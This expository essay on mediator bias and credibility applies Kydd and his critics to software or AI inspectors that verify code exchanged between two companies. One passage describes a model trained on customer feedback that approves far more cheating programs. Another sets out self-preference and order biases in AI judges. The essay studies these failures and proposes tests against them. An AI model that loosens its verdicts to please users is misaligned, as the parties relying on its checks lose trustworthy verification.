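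Doubling all of Alder's payoffs changes neither of these two solutions, whereas equal gains requires comparing a unit of Alder's payoff with a unit of Birch's. This is an advantage when the companies measure success differently. But both solutions depend on what each side would get without a deal. If Alder could convince Birch that Alder would get 2 on its own instead of 1, the Nash solution would let Alder pad about 21% of the time, and Alder would expect 5.25 and Birch 3.17. Reading code can't establish whether Alder's claim is true. Sending full lists every night may suit Birch better than Alder, but it doesn't require either company to believe the other's figures.

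### Why a peacemaker may not be believed

Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, argues that a mediator that wants only an agreement will not be believed when it urges one side to make a concession.

One of Kydd's cases is the Falklands crisis of 1982. The American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to warn Argentina's General Galtieri that Britain would fight. Galtieri answered that it wouldn't, and he was wrong. In 1999, Russian envoys told Slobodan Milosevic to take the threat of a NATO ground attack seriously, and he accepted NATO's terms. Kydd argues that Galtieri dismissed the warning because Haig sympathised with Britain, while Milosevic believed the Russians because they leaned towards Serbia and had no motive to exaggerate the danger. He acknowledges a rival account in which Russia no longer sided with Milosevic and the invasion threat mattered little.

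The argument needs these premises:

1. One side doesn't know how costly the other would find a fight.
2. The mediator has some information about this that the first side lacks.
3. The mediator can only talk. Lying costs it nothing, and it hasn't bound itself to be honest.
4. The mediator prefers a deal to a fight.
5. A larger concession makes a fight less likely.

Kydd combines these premises in a numerical example. Country 1 holds 0.6 of a territory worth 1. It would win a war with probability 0.4, and fighting would cost it 0.3. Country 2's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.4, so half the time it would rather fight than leave the border where it is. Country 1 proposes a division, which country 2 accepts or rejects by fighting. The mediator has a report on whether country 2 is ready to fight, and the report is right 60% of the time.

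If country 1 believes the mediator, it does best to keep 0.5 when told that country 2 is reluctant to fight, and only about 0.42 when told that country 2 is ready to fight. Suppose the mediator's report is "reluctant". Passing this on leads to a 20% chance of war, while lying reduces the chance to about 3%. A mediator that cares only about peace will therefore say that country 2 is ready to fight, whatever its report. Country 1 knows this and ignores the warning, even when it is true.

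The mediator becomes believable if it also wants country 1 to keep territory. If the mediator also loses 0.3 from a war, it tells the truth only if it values country 1's territory between about 0.78 and 1.38 times as much as country 1 does. It would invent danger to get a concession if it valued the territory less than that, and hide real danger to prevent one if it valued the territory more.

Kydd's conclusion that mediation reduces the likelihood of conflict in his model is too general. With the numbers above, the overall risk of war is 12.5% whether or not country 1 has a mediator it believes, because country 1 offers less after good news. By the same equations, a believed mediator cuts the risk from about 29% to 21% if country 2's cost could be as high as 0.7, but raises it from zero to about 3% if the cost could be no higher than 0.3.

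### Replies to Kydd

Much of the disagreement is about what "unbiased" means. Kydd's unbiased mediator has no preference about the border but wants to avoid war. Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, point out that a mediator who is also indifferent to war would be credible, since it would gain nothing by lying. In their example, country 2's cost of fighting is either 0.1 or 0.5, with equal probability. Without a mediator, country 1 does best to make a demand that only a high-cost opponent accepts, which leads to war half the time. If an indifferent mediator knows the cost and reports it, country 1 can adjust its demand and avoid war altogether.

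Rauchhaus (2006), in *Asymmetric Information, Mediation, and Conflict Management*, defines an impartial mediator differently, as one that prefers a settlement somewhere between the two under consideration. Such a mediator cares about the terms but doesn't want either side to win outright. His model suggests that impartial mediators will generally outperform biased ones.

Another reply is that an inspector has an outside source of information, because it reads the code and doesn't have to rely on what the companies say about it. Fey and Ramsay found no advantage for mediation when each side's secret is its own cost of fighting, but they assumed that the mediator knows only what the two sides tell it. They note that a 2003 model by Alastair Smith and Allan Stam, like Kydd's and Rauchhaus's, gives the mediator an outside source. In Smith and Stam's model, however, the uncertainty is about something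 that affects both sides' prospects.

Kydd later qualified his own argument in *When Can Mediators Build Trust?*, which considers mediators that help two sides trust each other. In a single encounter, such a mediator is credible only if it cares about the issue, has moderate views and isn't too averse to conflict. A mediator that leans towards one side is ineffective, and so is one that wants only cooperation, although concern for a reputation for honesty can make up for a limited amount of either fault. This model seems closer to the nightly exchange, where the inspector vouches that Birch's program will cooperate. The case against bias may therefore matter more to Alder and Birch than Kydd's earlier argument for some bias.

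### What the record of mediation shows

The evidence from real disputes is mixed. Kydd cites a study by Patrick Regan in which neutral interventions were associated with longer conflicts than biased ones. He also cites Christopher Gelpi's work on crises from 1918 to 1988, in which a challenger did worse if it was allied with the mediator. That fits the idea that a mediator can persuade its friend to concede. But, as Kydd notes, many of those mediators were great powers that may have used rewards and threats, so their allies may have conceded without believing them.

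Rauchhaus found in a statistical analysis that impartial mediators did better. Beber (2012) likewise argues in *International Mediation, Selection Effects, and the Question of Bias* that biased mediation is relatively ineffective. Fey and Ramsay reanalysed data on interstate disputes and found that mediators who only passed on information, without an outside source of their own, had no significant effect on whether a dispute ended.

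A mediator with ties to both sides may work better than one with ties to neither. *Leanings and Dealings* covers every civil war that international organisations mediated between 1975 and 2004, and reports that organisations whose members supported both sides outperformed those whose members stayed disinterested. Carnevale and Choi, in *Culture in the Mediation of International Disputes*, draw on laboratory research and anecdotes to argue that a mediator closer to one side can be effective, especially if it acts even-handedly.

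Mediators aren't assigned to wars at random, which is a problem for all comparisons of their success rates. *Bias and balance in civil war mediation* points out that mediators tend to get the disputes that the parties couldn't settle alone. Beber argues that the potential mediators most likely to resolve a dispute are unlikely to take it on. In the model of *Biased Mediation*, the parties accept a biased mediator if the bias is not too strong, and such a mediator can be as effective as an unbiased one. A high success rate among biased mediators might therefore show only that the parties had rejected the most biased ones.

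### Fixed programs and models trained to favour agreement

Applying Kydd's argument to software inspectors is an inference, since he didn't write about them. He did discuss the fixed-rule mediators of economic theory, but dismissed them as automatons unlike real diplomats. In particular, he doubted that a mediator who wanted peace would ever cause a conflict on purpose, as the mediator in *Mediation and Peace* must when it quits.

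A fixed program is an automaton, so his argument doesn't seem to apply to it. If both companies have checked the program and know it is the one running, they can believe its verdict even if it has no bias, because it will announce "no" whenever its rules require, however much everyone wants a deal. But a person still chooses the program. A firm that advertises how many deals its inspections produce may prefer a lenient checker, so the companies would have to judge the firm's motives as well as its code.

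A model trained to favour agreement is more like Kydd's peacemaker. Suppose a model starts out approving 95% of honest pairs and 40% of cheating programs. Honesty then pays 3.85 and cheating 3, so it can support cooperation. Its developers now train it further on feedback from customers, who are happier when they get a deal, and four-fifths of its remaining noes become yeses:

| | Before training | After training |
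|---|---|---|
| **Honest pairs approved** | 95% | 99% |
| **Cheating programs approved** | 40% | 88% |
| **Payoff from honesty** | 3.85 | 3.97 |
| **Payoff from cheating** | 3.00 | 5.40 |

The model now approves more honest pairs, but nobody has a reason to submit an honest program. This could happen without anyone intending it, since an honest customer notices a false rejection immediately and may never hear about cheats that passed. The developers could avoid this by rewarding the model for correct verdicts on programs whose faults they already know, whether or not a deal followed.

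### AI judges

A model with no preference for agreement can still favour one company. Language models that compare pieces of text tend to prefer text they wrote, text from related models, or whichever option comes first. Suppose Birch's programmers wrote their code with help from the same model that runs the inspector, and Alder's used another. The inspector might judge Birch's code more leniently, or it might miss flaws that the model also missed when helping to write it.

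A model's bias when choosing the better of two answers may differ in size from its bias when checking one program against a condition. If the inspector's own model writes fewer faulty programs, its programs should pass more often, so a higher approval rate isn't necessarily favouritism. A fair test would plant the same faults in programs by several models and compare how often the inspector missed them.

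Bias from the order in which the inspector reads the programs is easier to deal with. Suppose the inspector reads both programs together, and a cheating program passes half the time if it comes first and one time in ten if it comes second. If Alder's program always comes first, the result is the unequal rates in the earlier example. The inspector could run both orders and announce yes only if it approves in both runs. A cheating program from either company then passes at most 10% of the time, though the extra run also gives honest programs another chance to fail. If the condition applies to each program alone, the inspector can avoid the problem entirely by reading the programs in separate sessions.

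### Swapping the inputs

The simplest test of neutrality is to submit the same two programs again with the companies' names and positions exchanged. If the verdict changes, the inspector was responding to something other than the programs. The test takes little effort, and the companies can run it on dummy programs without revealing any secrets.

It won't detect a bias against a style of programming, because the style moves with the program. The companies can test for that bias by writing matching programs in each company's style and planting the same faults in both. If the inspector misses 20 of 40 faults in Alder's style and 4 of 40 in Birch's, the difference is obvious. Smaller differences require many more faults. Reliably telling a 5% miss rate from a 3% one takes about 1,500 in each style. Even then, the result covers only faults that the testers thought of, and a cheat will look for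 others.

Swapping the names also can't reveal an unfair condition. The rule about scores above 0.8 treats both names alike but still takes ten times as many accounts from Birch.

### Hiding who is who

People may favour whoever chose them, even without a bribe. Wolters Kluwer's *Blind Appointments and International Arbitrators* describes an experiment in which 266 participants decided how two parties to a dispute should share the costs. The researchers randomly varied who had supposedly appointed each participant. Being appointed by one party made a participant about 20 percentage points more likely to shift costs to the other party. The researchers suggest concealing from arbitrators who appointed them, but note clear limitations in their experiment.

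Alder and Birch could keep the inspector's operators from learning which company chose or recommended them, and remove both companies' names from the code. But the code may still reveal its owner through its database fields, its programming language or the way its functions are laid out. The companies could test for this by having another model guess the owner of each program in a set of dummy programs with the names removed. If it guessed correctly much more than half the time, removing the names would do little to hide the owner.

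Hiding the parties' identities from a checker prevents only bias that depends on knowing them. A checker that handles Birch's language badly will still do so when it doesn't know the program is Birch's.

### Inspectors chosen by each side

The companies could also accept that every inspector is biased and use inspectors with opposite biases. Suppose Alder's preferred inspector passes half of Alder's cheating programs and a tenth of Birch's, while Birch's preferred inspector passes half of Birch's and a tenth of Alder's. If both inspectors must approve a program, a cheating program from either company passes at most 10% of the time, or 5% if the inspectors' errors are independent. Adding a third independent inspector that passes 30% of both companies' cheating programs, and letting the majority decide, raises that 5% to 20%.

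Each company could instead have its preferred inspector check only the other's program. The 10% limit still holds, and honest programs face one check instead of two. The sound part of Kydd's argument also applies here, since Alder will more readily believe good news about Birch from an inspector that leans towards Alder. Neither company gains from making its inspector unreasonably strict, because it loses 3 from a false no. But an inspector chosen by Birch would then see Alder's code, so the safeguards against leaks would have to be very good.

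Arbitration panels often include members appointed by each party, which critics say introduces bias. Rogers (2023), in *Reconceptualizing the Party-Appointed Arbitrator and the Meaning of Impartiality*, replies that most of the empirical claims behind this criticism are deeply flawed. In any case, balancing a panel of inspectors helps only if they differ from one another, and the companies determine the panel's condition.

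### Neutrality that outsiders can see

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, proposed a standard he called "credible neutrality" in a 2020 essay. A mechanism meets it if people can easily see from its design that it doesn't discriminate for or against anyone in particular. His four rules for building such a mechanism are to keep particular people and outcomes out of its design, make the code public and its execution verifiable, keep it simple, and not change it too often.

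These rules suit a small proof checker very well. Alder and Birch could each read it, see that no line mentions either of them, and confirm that it hadn't changed since the last inspection. They suit a language model badly, because even if its weights are public, nobody can tell from reading them whether they favour Birch, and its developers may replace it every few months.

The rules also conflict in practice. If tests show that the checker rejects too many of Birch's honest programs, fixing it means changing it, and Alder may suspect that this was done to favor Birch. The companies could agree in advance on a date for revisions and a set of test programs that every new version must pass.

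Buterin's standard is about how a mechanism treats people, and he recognised that people differ in needs and abilities. A public, simple and unchanging rule can therefore still suit one company much better than the other. The 0.8 threshold would satisfy all four of his rules. To find out how much it would hurt each of them, Alder and Birch would have to count the accounts on each side, and each would need some way to check the other's count.
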